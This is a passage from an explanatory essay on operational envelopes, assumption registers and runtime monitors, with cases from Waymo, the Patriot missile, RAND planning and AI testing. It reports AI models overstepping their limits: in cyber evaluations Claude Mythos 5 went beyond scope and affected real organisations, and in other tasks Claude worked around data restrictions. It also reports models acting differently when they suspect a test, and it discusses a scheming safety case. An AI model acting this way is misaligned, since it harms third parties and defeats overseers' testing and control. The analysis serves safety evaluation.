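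Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own on 30 July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that, according to the company, a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic counted four incidents across seven runs of that partner's evaluations. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, and none specified which systems were in scope.

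The false belief that the models were isolated had weakened two other precautions. It was part of the reason for running the models without safeguards, and it led the testers to give the models a wrong description of their surroundings. Ariane 5's backup guidance unit failed in a similar way, because it depended on the same assumption as the primary unit.

At first Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures and said that Claude appeared to have mistaken real targets for part of the exercise. By September it had changed its mind. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had considerable evidence that it was on the real internet but kept describing its surroundings as simulated. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer evidence, the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So the environment was outside $E$, and the model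 also had a defect. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but still wants the model to behave acceptably when isolation fails.

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Mythos 5 internet access because a real attacker would have it. They relied on the model to stay within the task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter control of internet access and monitoring of evaluations as they run.

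These were all hacking exercises, and Anthropic thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Its next report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), suggested a wider but milder problem. The cases it describes arose from tasks such as searching the web, filling in forms and collecting data. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, for example, and in other cases worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

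Anthropic thinks clearer task boundaries might have prevented some of these failures. It notes that people give Claude ambiguous tasks every day. Clearer instructions would therefore make the evaluations safer but less like normal use.

### A test that resembles use

A sealed environment with tidy instructions may also be easier for a model to recognise as a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

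A pneumonia model gives the same output for an X-ray whether a researcher or a doctor uploads it, but a language model may respond to signs in the text that it is being tested. Testers therefore need a further envelope assumption, that the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. The blogger cheema (2026) calls this "evaluation invariance" in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

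Let $w$ be the proportion of test runs in which the model suspects a test. Let $b_1$ be the rate of harmful actions in those runs and $b_0$ the rate in the others. The tester measures

$$r = w\,b_1 + (1-w)\,b_0$$

In an extreme case, the model never does harm when it suspects a test and does harm 5% of the time otherwise. With $w = 0.96$, the measured rate of harm is 0.2%. If the model never suspects a test in real use, the rate there is 5%, which is 25 times the measured rate.

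Suspicion also weakens the evidence from a test with no harmful actions. If 1,000 independent runs produce none, a standard rule gives an upper limit on the true rate of about $3/1{,}000$, or 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But only about 40 of those runs would be free of suspicion, and 40 clean runs support a limit of $3/40$, or 7.5%. The tester would need 25,000 runs to get 1,000 without suspicion.

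This is the worst case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it would anyway. There is less evidence on how much the suspicion changes its behaviour, which is what matters. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. Anthropic examined the internal states of Mythos 5.2 during audits and judged that test awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, the company does not say how much the choices changed or in which direction.

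Testers cannot solve this by discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed any awareness of them in only 2.3% of interactions. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) distinguished test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of Llama 3.3, an open model. Their method correctly classed existing safety tests as tests, which suggests that those tests already looked artificial to the model.

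Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise against excusing such results on the grounds that the model knew nobody would be hurt. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. Bad behaviour in a recognisable test is therefore still important evidence, though good behaviour there is weaker evidence than it would be if the model believed the situation was real.

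More realistic tests help somewhat. UK AISI built an evaluation that imitates a coding agent's work inside an AI company, and models considered much less often that they might be in a test. Two Claude models made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research in UK AISI's tests, but it did not conclude that they would never do so in real conditions. It had tried only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that test awareness might have affected the models' behavior.

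### Whether a general-purpose model can have an envelope

People discovered most of these limits by exceeding them. Perhaps no one could have listed them beforehand for a system that accepts any text on any subject.

GPT-4o could handle a set of facts in one message and fail when the same facts were spread over five, so a list of permitted topics wouldn't be enough to define a model's operating boundary. People also find new uses faster than testers can study the old ones. Anthropic says that building alignment evaluations that give a representative picture of a model in deployment is an open research problem. If nobody can say where the boundary lies, a document that claims to describe it could give users false confidence.

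However, an operating envelope extends only as far as the evidence, so any model with some evidence behind it has one, even if nobody has written it down. OpenAI described part of ChatGPT's envelope when it wrote that the safeguards work better in short exchanges. Many of the conditions that mattered in these cases also don't depend on what the text is about. Software can count the messages in a conversation and check which tools the model has, which interface it is running on and whether the safeguards are active. An ODD scheme for AI systems could list all of these conditions.

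Some of the disagreement disappears if one asks about a particular property $S$, because each has its own set of environments, $E_S$. If $S$ is "the assistant sends no email", $E_S$ includes every deployment in which the assistant has no means of sending email, whatever the user types. The developer still has to verify that the means are absent, as the sandbox incidents showed. If $S$ is "the assistant gives sound medical advice", nobody knows the extent of $E_S$, though a trial with real patients could establish part of it.

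Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly makes separate claims about catastrophic harm from use inside the company and from use by customers, and it names the models it covers. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A general-purpose model can have an envelope in this sense, but only for a stated property in a stated kind of deployment, because a claim that the model is simply "safe" specifies no $E$ that anyone could check.

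Some envelopes would be easy to write but too narrow to be useful. For example, OpenAI could state that its evidence on suicidal users covers only the first 50 messages of a conversation. But a person in crisis may well write more than 50, and if ChatGPT abstained at that point, it could leave them without help when they need it most. OpenAI therefore has to extend its evidence to longer conversations, and it has begun to test ChatGPT with simulated extended conversations about mental health.

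## Writing the envelope down

The programmers of Ariane 4's guidance unit had a sound reason for leaving a variable unprotected, but Ariane 5's engineers reused the code without a clear statement of that reason. The Patriot project office warned crews about "very long run times" without giving a number of hours. In both cases, somebody knew the limit or could have quickly worked it out, but the people who needed it didn't have it. Engineers can use an assumption register to pass such knowledge on.

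### What an entry needs

A useful entry gives the assumption, why safety depends on it, the evidence for it, a measurable limit, a sign that it is failing, who is responsible for it, and how to respond if it fails.

The Patriot project office could have written one on 11 February 1991, two weeks before the attack on Dhahran. The assumption was that crews restarted the computer every few hours. Safety depended on it because the clock error grew with running time and moved the range gate off the target. The limit was 20 hours, and a battery running for 12 hours would have been a sensible warning signal. The project office was the natural owner, and the response was a reboot. The office would have had little to write under "evidence". It had no recordings from American batteries, and the Israeli ones came from a battery that had run for eight hours, longer than officials supposed any other battery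 ran. Seeing that gap on paper might have prompted someone to ask the American crews how long they ran theirs.

An incomplete entry may be no help. In 2008 TEPCO had a tsunami estimate of 15.7 metres for a site at 10 metres, but it had not decided beforehand what to do if an estimate exceeded ground level, and it asked for more study. Millstone had a written limit of 250 hours. An owner assigned to compare it with the outage log could have noticed the problem after the first early unloading, and staff would not have kept unloading early for 17 years.

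A safety argument usually needs all its assumptions to hold at once. Suppose there are $k$ of them, and assumption $i$ has a chance $p_i$ of failing during the year, independently of the others. The chance that they all hold is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i)$$

If a safety argument rests on 20 independent assumptions, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that all of them hold for the year is 82%. At least one fails in nearly one year in five. The system may still be safe in such a year, but someone needs to check whether it is.

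### Assumption-Based Planning

The research organisation RAND developed a method for finding such assumptions while helping the US Army plan for the long term around the end of the Cold War. Army planners had been projecting current trends into a likely future, which is a poor guide when the world is changing quickly. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) instead describes a five-step method that starts from an existing plan and identifies the assumptions it depends on.

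1. Planners list the plan's important assumptions. An assumption is an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies the plan, and it is important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan.
2. They pick out the vulnerable ones, which a plausible event could overturn within the period that the plan covers.
3. They define signposts, events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in an assumption's vulnerability.
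4. They define shaping actions, which usually try to keep an assumption true.
5. They define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails anyway.

In a 2002 book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar called these assumptions "load-bearing" instead of "important" and explained the steps with a plan for a restaurant dinner. If the car has been giving trouble, taking it in for repair is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging one. On the Patriot, an order to reboot every few hours would have been a shaping action because it would have kept the runs short. The corrected software was a hedging action because it made long runs harmless.

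An assumption can matter a great deal to an organisation without being load-bearing. The Army assumed it would fight alongside other nations' forces and had spent heavily on preparing to do so, but its operations would stay much the same if it fought alone. Its assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was load-bearing, because the whole concept would be at risk if they weren't.

Nobody had written that second assumption down. When Dewar and Levin examined a draft of future Army doctrine, they and its writers agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. In the sample that Dewar and colleagues print, only the implicit ones are arguably load-bearing. To find the implicit assumptions, the researchers looked for choices in the plan, such as a preference for attack over defence, and asked what would have to be true for each choice to be right. They also looked for gaps.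 The doctrine relied on long-range weapons but had no discussion of what to do if they proved ineffective. A developer could read a test plan the same way and notice, for example, that it covers refunds in detail but omits customers who come back the next day.

Dewar suggests showing the list to outsiders with a note that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, because people enjoy adding something obvious that the planners missed. The list can grow too long to use. The 1993 report describes 2,000 assumptions as clearly too many, but it advises against cutting the list early and recommends that the organisation's leaders approve any cuts. Otherwise a planner could quietly drop an assumption that later fails.

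The evidence that the method works is thin. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term could prove that it works, and they judge it by whether planners find it useful. In late 2000, Dewar's team pointed out to a manufacturing company that its plans assumed continued economic growth. The market declined before the company had fully considered that possibility, and Dewar can say only that the company "was not entirely surprised". This is the inventor's own account, and it includes no comparison with a similar company that didn't use the method.

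RAND designed the method for assumptions about the future, but some assumptions in an engineering project are false from the first day. Anthropic's testers wrongly believed that their partner's test environment had no internet connection, and a signpost for a future change would not have helped them. The 1993 definition does cover this case. One of its examples is the statement that the Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks, which looks like a fact but rests on indirect measurement. "The sandbox is offline" is likewise an assumption until someone tests it by trying to connect from inside.

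### A register for a customer-service agent

For example, an online shop might have an AI agent that answers questions about orders and can refund up to £100 without approval. The safety property is that the shop doesn't lose money through refunds that its rules forbid. A short register might look like this.

| | Conversation length | Outside text | Refund delay | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
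| Assumption | Conversations stay under 30 messages | The agent reads text only from the shop and the customer | A refund leaves the shop's account after 24 hours | The supplier keeps the same model |
| Why safety depends on it | The agent may lose track of the refund rules | A stranger's text could instruct it to pay | Staff can cancel a wrong refund in time | A new model may apply the rules differently |
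| Evidence | 2,000 simulated conversations | An engineer's check of the tool list | The payment company's contract | Version number in the logs |
| Limit | 30 messages | No tool that opens web pages, email or attachments | 24 hours | The tested version only |
| Signal | 1% of conversations reach 27 messages | Any change to the tool list | Notice of faster payments | A new version number |
| Owner | Head of customer support | Lead engineer | Finance manager | Lead engineer |
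| Response | Pass the customer to a person at message 30; extend the tests | Switch off refunds until retested | Require approval for every refund | Return to the old version or retest |

The signal for conversation length has to come early enough for the shop to extend its tests. If a quantity is rising towards a limit $L$ at a rate $v$, and the response takes a time $\tau$, the signal should come no later than

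$$L - v\tau$$

Suppose the longest 1% of conversations now have at least 22 messages, that figure rises by one a month, and new tests take three months. The signal should then come at $30 - 1 \times 3 = 27$ messages. The tool list can change without such warning, because an engineer can add a web browser in an afternoon. The software should therefore switch off refunds as soon as the list changes.

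The shop would be most likely to overlook its assumption that refunds are delayed. The people who built the agent may never have thought about it, but they would find it by asking why everyone felt comfortable letting the agent pay refunds unsupervised. They felt comfortable because a clerk looks through the refunds every morning, before the money leaves. If the payment company then introduces instant refunds, customers will welcome the change, but the clerk will be checking refunds that have already been paid. As a shaping action, the shop could negotiate 60 days' notice of any change in payment times. As a hedge, it could build the approval screen now, so that staff could start using it the day refunds become instant.

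The register still has gaps. The ban on web pages and email doesn't keep out all outside text, because a customer can paste a stranger's text into the chat. Three of the four responses also give staff more work, and may not be possible if the shop has cut its support team since it introduced the agent. The register should therefore include the number of staff available.

### What existing formats record

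Developers rarely start from a blank page, because several fields already have forms for describing where a system works.

For driving, the main standard is ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), which sorts conditions into scenery, environment and moving elements such as other road users. It has separate headings for details such as the road surface, temporary structures, rainfall and connectivity. A developer can include a condition, exclude it or make it depend on another, for instance by allowing heavy rain only below a certain speed.

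ISO also separates the ODD from the conditions where someone intends to use the vehicle, which it calls the target operational domain. If $E$ is the ODD and $R$ is the target domain, then

$$R \setminus E$$

is the set of conditions that the vehicle can expect to meet and that its designers have not covered. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything in the target domain, and it therefore wants an objective boundary and a fallback manoeuvre for when the vehicle crosses it. But the standard excludes monitoring requirements and basic test procedures from its scope, and a classification of conditions has no obvious place for the reason behind each one.

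*Operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, was an earlier specification of the same kind. BSI withdrew it in March 2025. The new edition, *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), is a guide to applying the ISO standard rather than a competing specification.

Developers usually document AI models in model cards, which report a model's intended use, test conditions, performance and limitations, and in system cards, which do the same for a system built from several parts. These cards contain a good deal of evidence, but it concerns the model under conditions that the developer or a benchmark's organisers chose. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that an agent with read-only access in a sandbox poses a different risk from the same product with live credentials. Similarly,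 a voter could not learn from a card for Claude whether another company's product had the election safeguards switched on.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed an ODD for AI in general, in a paper that reappeared as a preprint in 2026. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable task, and that aviation regulators don't try to do anything similar. They certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and there is no certificate for vehicles in general. Developers should therefore assess a model separately for each intended use. The scheme has five categories:

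- the application, such as law or health
- the people involved, including those whose data the system uses
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as training data or an interface
- protected characteristics, such as age and disability
- assets, such as money and computing power

The list of people includes nine possible purposes for a human in the loop. One is "warm body", a reminder that "a human checks it" can mean very little. The scheme works well as a set of prompts because assessors must consider every category, even where they see no risk. But it gives no numbers, and it has a category for the interface but none for conversation length or the list of tools, although Khlaaf encourages developers to add categories.

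The draft that Hsu and colleagues circulated in September 2026 comes closest to a register. Their unit is one agent as a particular bank has set it up, and its scope has five parts:

$$(T,\; O,\; A^{+},\; A^{-},\; C)$$

$T$ is how much the agent does on its own, on a scale from 0 to 4. $O$ is its operational design domain (ODD), $A^{+}$ and $A^{-}$ are the actions it may and may not take, and $C$ is the set of controls around it. Actions are graded mainly by how hard they are to undo, so drafting an email ranks well below moving funds.

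One example is a coding agent that may read code, run tests and propose changes, but may not merge or deploy them. Its profile is valid for one month or until a material change to the model, tools or controls, whichever comes first. The profile also names an owner, lists the changes that would void it and records whether each statement was measured or only asserted.

The profile can also expose practical drift. At tier 2, a person approves every material action. If the logs show that reviewers approve everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues reclassify the agent as tier 3, regardless of its settings. Any register entry that relies on human approval could use the same signals, such as how long reviewers take and how often they reject an action.

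Short validity periods create a lot of work, though. The bank BNY reports more than 125 live AI uses on its internal platform, and renewing a profile for each one every month would mean more than 1,500 new profiles a year. Hsu and colleagues hope to generate the simplest profiles largely automatically and to let agents on a shared platform inherit some of its guarantees. They have not yet tested the scheme on a range of real agents. A profile also has no field for why a condition matters. For the shop's agent, it could record that staff can reverse refunds but might leave out that this depends on a payment company's delay.

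The strength of a safety case is that its author has to explain how each piece of evidence supports a claim. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI developers have adopted the term but neglected much of the practice. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system, whereas published work on AI safety cases concentrates on the decision to deploy. Feakins and colleagues warn that this could lead to "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision the company has already made.

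| Part of a register entry | Driving ODD | Model card | Khlaaf's scheme | Agent profile | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Evidence | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable limit | Yes | Sometimes | No | Yes | If the author adds it |
| Signal of failure | No | No | No | Yes | If the author adds it |
| Owner | No | No | No | Yes | Varies |
| Response | Fallback manoeuvre | No | No | Yes | If the author adds it |

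A developer could cover every row by combining an agent profile with a safety case. The harder problem is keeping the two consistent when one of them changes every month.

### A review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. The case concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro. Let $H$ be severe harm from the model, $K$ the ability to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans could, and $W$ situational awareness, the model's understanding of its own circumstances. The argument had two premises:

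$$H \Rightarrow (K \land W), \qquad \neg K \lor \neg W$$

The first premise is that a misaligned model would need both abilities to cause severe harm. The second, which DeepMind based on tests, is that the model lacks at least one of them. Together they imply that the model cannot cause severe harm.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, with little involvement from the company. They praise DeepMind for publishing the argument and for being unusually explicit about its structure, but they couldn't tell what environment it covered. DeepMind said it applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory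 and other software around it.

Among the assumptions behind the first premise, the reviewers also found that people under ordinary oversight were assumed to be unable to cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do. Barrett and colleagues offer two counterexamples in which nobody was hiding anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

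The Knight Capital loss was well below the $1 billion the reviewers use to define severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage is a better example, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. But it was an accident, and a saboteur would have to know in advance which ordinary-looking change would get through and do that much damage. That might take great skill but not necessarily much stealth, so the assumption looks weak.

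DeepMind expected the argument to hold for immediate successors of the model within four months. Barrett and colleagues regard this limit as informal, because DeepMind didn't tie it to anything measurable. They ask for at least three additions. Validity boundaries would specify the model version, the deployment and the level of capability beyond which the case no longer holds. A boundary might read "this model, with these tools, used by these teams, until a model passes two of the five stealth tests". Re-evaluation triggers would list events that require a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in test results or a wider deployment. Monitoring would record strange behaviour and near misses during use and feed them back into the risk assessment.

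Such boundaries matter more in AI than in most industries, because developers are working to make the assumption false. They try to improve situational awareness and planning because these make a model more useful. A nuclear plant's design also relies on an assumption about earthquake strength, but the operator's work doesn't affect how strong earthquakes are.

The review took six people about three months, at roughly a day a week each. If a case holds for four months, a review of that length would leave only a month before the case expired. Reviewers would have to start before the model is ready or work much faster. The reviewers also couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard required for a deployment decision.

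### Waymo's written limits

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, must describe its ODD to California regulators. Its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain*, filed in August 2026, is short and broad. It covers freeways, city streets, rural roads, car parks and driveways, at all speed limits and times of day, and in "all rain, fog, and other conditions". The main exclusion is driverless operation on roads with widespread snow or ice. A separate clause lets Waymo restrict its cars further at particular times, near certain road features or in certain weather. If a car encounters conditions outside the limits in force, its driving system should be able to reach a minimal risk condition.

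On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's account to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes this as a defect affecting all 3,791 units of the driving system. On faster roads, a car might slow for a flooded lane without stopping, and could then lose control.

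Waymo owns all the cars, and on the same day it used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow their approved scope of operation, excluding more of the conditions in which they might meet a flooded fast road. Four days later its safety board decided on a recall. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

The flood was within the written ODD, which covers all rain and all speed limits. When a safety claim is conditional on $E$, a failure inside $E$ is a defect, and Waymo reported this failure as one. With a narrower ODD, the company might have been able to argue that the car was somewhere it should not have been. A broad ODD has the merit of leaving the company responsible for more of what its cars do, but it is little help in predicting where the cars will fail.

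Waymo's first remedy was to shrink $E$ to exclude the conditions that exposed the defect. That was a sensible temporary measure, but the public description didn't change. The August filing has the same weather clause that the state approved in March 2025, and it doesn't mention that Waymo had begun keeping cars away from some roads in some weather. The clause on further restrictions permits this, and Waymo shouldn't have to wait for a new filing before keeping cars out of a storm. But it could publish a dated list of the restrictions that stay in force for weeks or months.

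### Construction zones and the freeway ban

In June Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because of a different problem. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the software had repeatedly failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. The incidents happened in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May, and some cars had driven past ramp-closure signs.

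In November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold back the traffic behind them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the department called the repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard" and noted that they had continued despite restrictions and corrective actions after similar incidents on 18 May.

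Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company had also temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated its performance.

Waymo's overall safety record is good. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues, researchers at Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with benchmarks for human drivers and found far fewer crashes with injuries. But they published this before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, so it is weak evidence about freeways. A crash record would also leave out the three entries on Route 101, because nobody crashed. Those entries still endangered the workers behind the barriers, and another one could cause harm.

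### Which failures a finer document would have caught

The flood is the most likely candidate. ISO 34503 lists rainfall and the road surface under separate headings, which matters because a road can stay flooded after the rain stops. A developer filling in the road surface heading would have had to decide how much standing water the car could cross. The car had already detected the water, so it could have used that limit if Waymo had paired it with an instruction to stop. Waymo says its cars tend to slow down as rain gets heavier, which is reasonable for rain but not for water too deep to drive through.

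The limit on water would need to be a depth or something else the car can estimate. If the rule were to stop for any water, cars would block the road after every shower, much as Waymo's cars did when they halted at intersections during a San Francisco blackout.

Construction zones are harder to exclude, because a car can't avoid a closure it doesn't recognise. Waymo could have used the heading for temporary structures in ISO's scheme to exclude freeway construction before April. But a written exclusion would have helped only if it had led Waymo to find out about closures some other way, such as from the state's schedule of roadworks, and to put them on the map as it later did with roads at risk of flooding. The map would still have missed closures that started early or moved.

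Missing documentation can't have been the main problem by November, because the June recall had put the failure in writing and both the regulator and the company knew about it. In register terms, they had an assumption, a reason and clear evidence that the assumption was false, but their response did not work. Three cars made the same mistake at the same closure, which suggests a shared fault rather than bad luck, as with the two guidance units on Ariane 5.

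The traffic break falls somewhere between the flood and the construction zones. Anyone listing what happens on a Californian freeway could have thought of police slowing traffic, and writing it down would have prompted a test. The car would still have needed to recognise what the officers were doing.

Paoletto reports that Waymo will have to prove its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions before they return to the freeways. "Other complex road conditions" is nearly as vague as the ODD statement's "other conditions", and Waymo and the DMV will need to agree on what the phrase includes before anyone can test whether the cars meet the requirement.

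## Detecting departure from the envelope during use

A written limit is of little use unless someone can tell when the system has crossed it. Runtime monitors detect such crossings during operation, but an alarm also has to lead to action. Waymo's car, for example, detected the flood and kept driving.

Engineers use monitors to check whether the system has left its declared conditions, whether the current input is unlike the training data, and whether the model is likely to be wrong about that input. The answers can differ. An X-ray from a new scanner may be unlike the training data and still be easy for a pneumonia model to classify. The model may still misclassify a blurred X-ray from the hospital's usual scanner, even if it resembles the training data. And if the hospital has declared the model suitable only for adults, a child's X-ray is outside the declared conditions even if the model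 classifies it correctly.

### Direct checks

Where a limit is a number or a list, software can compare it with the current state. The Patriot needed a counter of hours since the last restart, and the online shop's agent needs a count of messages and a list of enabled tools. A car can compare its position with a map of approved roads. These checks take almost no computation, and their only errors come from measurement. A count of messages is exact, while a check on the user's language is slightly less reliable because the program that identifies the language can misjudge short or mixed messages.

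If the limits on several quantities depend on each other, as with an aircraft's altitude and speed, the check can use a region derived from data, like the one Christensen and colleagues built for the collision-avoidance system. They deliberately avoided neural networks for this. A learned detector would need its own training and safety argument, and therefore its own ODD.

A direct check needs a sensor for every condition, and often there isn't one. Dario and colleagues studied a system that finds the runway in images taken as an aircraft comes in to land. Its ODD requires clear daylight and no fog, but their image collection didn't record the weather, so they could check only the aircraft's position and angle. They still used this check before the system ran, to filter the 12,212 training images. Only 64% were inside the ODD, and they removed the rest.

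### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues then added two statistical monitors to the direct check, so that each of the three questions had its own monitor. They tested the model on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were absent from its training data. It was wrong on 20.2% of the images, by a strict standard that counted a loosely placed box around the runway as an error.

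The direct check rejected an image if the aircraft was outside a declared landing cone, which allowed, for example, a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a bank of up to 10 degrees either way. An image monitor measured four simple properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of edge detail, and rejected images with extreme values. A model monitor checked values inside the network just before its output, and rejected an image if they fell outside the range recorded for correct detections in training.

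| Monitor | Errors that got through (% of all images) | Good images rejected (% of all images) | Error rate among accepted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Landing-cone check | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Image monitor | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Model monitor | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| All three | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

The first two columns of figures come from the experiment, and the last is calculated from them. Together the monitors stopped about half of the errors, but they also rejected 41% of all the images. Rejecting the same number at random would have cut the errors from 20.2% to 12.0%, so the monitors' selection of images accounts for only another 1.5 percentage points. The model monitor did best relative to the number of images it rejected, catching nearly twice as many errors as rejecting that many at random would have.

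The landing-cone check is partly justified because it is meant to keep the model within the conditions the developers have evidence for, not to predict errors. In this test, the model was right on 78% of the images outside the cone and 80% of those inside, so leaving the declared conditions made little difference to accuracy, but the developers could not have known that without testing outside the cone.

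The monitors differed more when the researchers damaged the images. With the strongest random noise, the model failed on 82% of images. The image monitor rejected every one, while the model monitor caught only about one failure in 17. The noise had disturbed the internal values that the model monitor relied on. The landing-cone check could not detect the damage because the aircraft's recorded position had not changed. With a medium level of frosted blur, the model failed on 39% of images, and the image and model monitors together caught fewer than a third of those failures.

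Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use. An aircraft's camera takes many images on one approach, and some can be lost. But a patch of fog or an odd angle lasts several seconds, so the rejected images would tend to be consecutive.

### Scoring a single input

Most research on unfamiliar inputs concerns classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes. The usual method gives every input a score and rejects those on the wrong side of a threshold.

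The simplest score is the model's confidence in its own answer. If the model assigns the input $x$ a probability $p(y=c \mid x)$ of belonging to each class $c$, the score is the largest of these:

$$s(x) = \max_c \; p(y=c \mid x)$$

A pneumonia model that gives an X-ray 97% for "pneumonia" and 3% for "healthy" has a score of 0.97. If it gives 55% and 45%, the score is 0.55, and a hospital might send the X-ray to a radiologist.

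Another common score uses the features, which are the numbers that the network computes just before it chooses a class. Write $e(x)$ for the features of an input, $\mu_c$ for their average over the training examples of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ for the matrix that describes their normal spread. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

$$d(x) = \min_c \,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

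Dividing by the spread makes the distance depend on how much a feature normally varies. With a single feature, an input 2 units from the average has a distance of 16 if the normal spread is 0.5, but only 0.25 if the spread is 4.

Developers often set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass. This fixes the false alarm rate at 5%, so the detector's quality depends on how many inputs from outside the envelope it catches.

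### When most alarms are false

Departures are usually rare, so even a detector with a 5% false alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system receives a million inputs and 0.1% of them are outside the envelope. A detector that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others will raise 950 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones.

| | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the envelope | 1,000 | 950 |
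| Inside the envelope | 999,000 | 49,950 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,900 |

Fewer than 2% of the alarms are true. If staff spend a minute on each alarm, they will need about 850 hours to find 950 departures, and will still miss 50. For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%, more than fifty times lower. The pneumonia model had a milder form of this problem in the clinic with few ill patients.

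Staff could review only the inputs that both of two detectors flag. If the second detector were equally good and made its mistakes independently, about 900 true alarms and 2,500 false ones would remain, so just over a quarter would be true. In practice, two detectors often flag the same unusual but harmless inputs. The runway experiment instead rejected an image if any one of its monitors flagged it, which catches more errors but raises more false alarms.

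The total number of alarms can be informative even when a single alarm isn't. With 0.1% of inputs outside the envelope, the detector raises about 509 alarms per 10,000 inputs. If the share rises to 1%, it raises about 590. Chance alone moves the count by about 22 in either direction, so a rise of 81 is unlikely to be chance. The shop would know that something about its customers had changed, though not which inputs were outside the envelope.

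### Tests on batches and tests that never stop

The standard way to compare groups of inputs is a two-sample test. An engineer takes scores from a reference period and from today, and for each value $v$ works out the proportion of scores at or below it, $F_{\text{ref}}(v)$ and $F_{\text{new}}(v)$. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two:

$$D = \max_v \,\lvert F_{\text{ref}}(v) - F_{\text{new}}(v)\rvert$$

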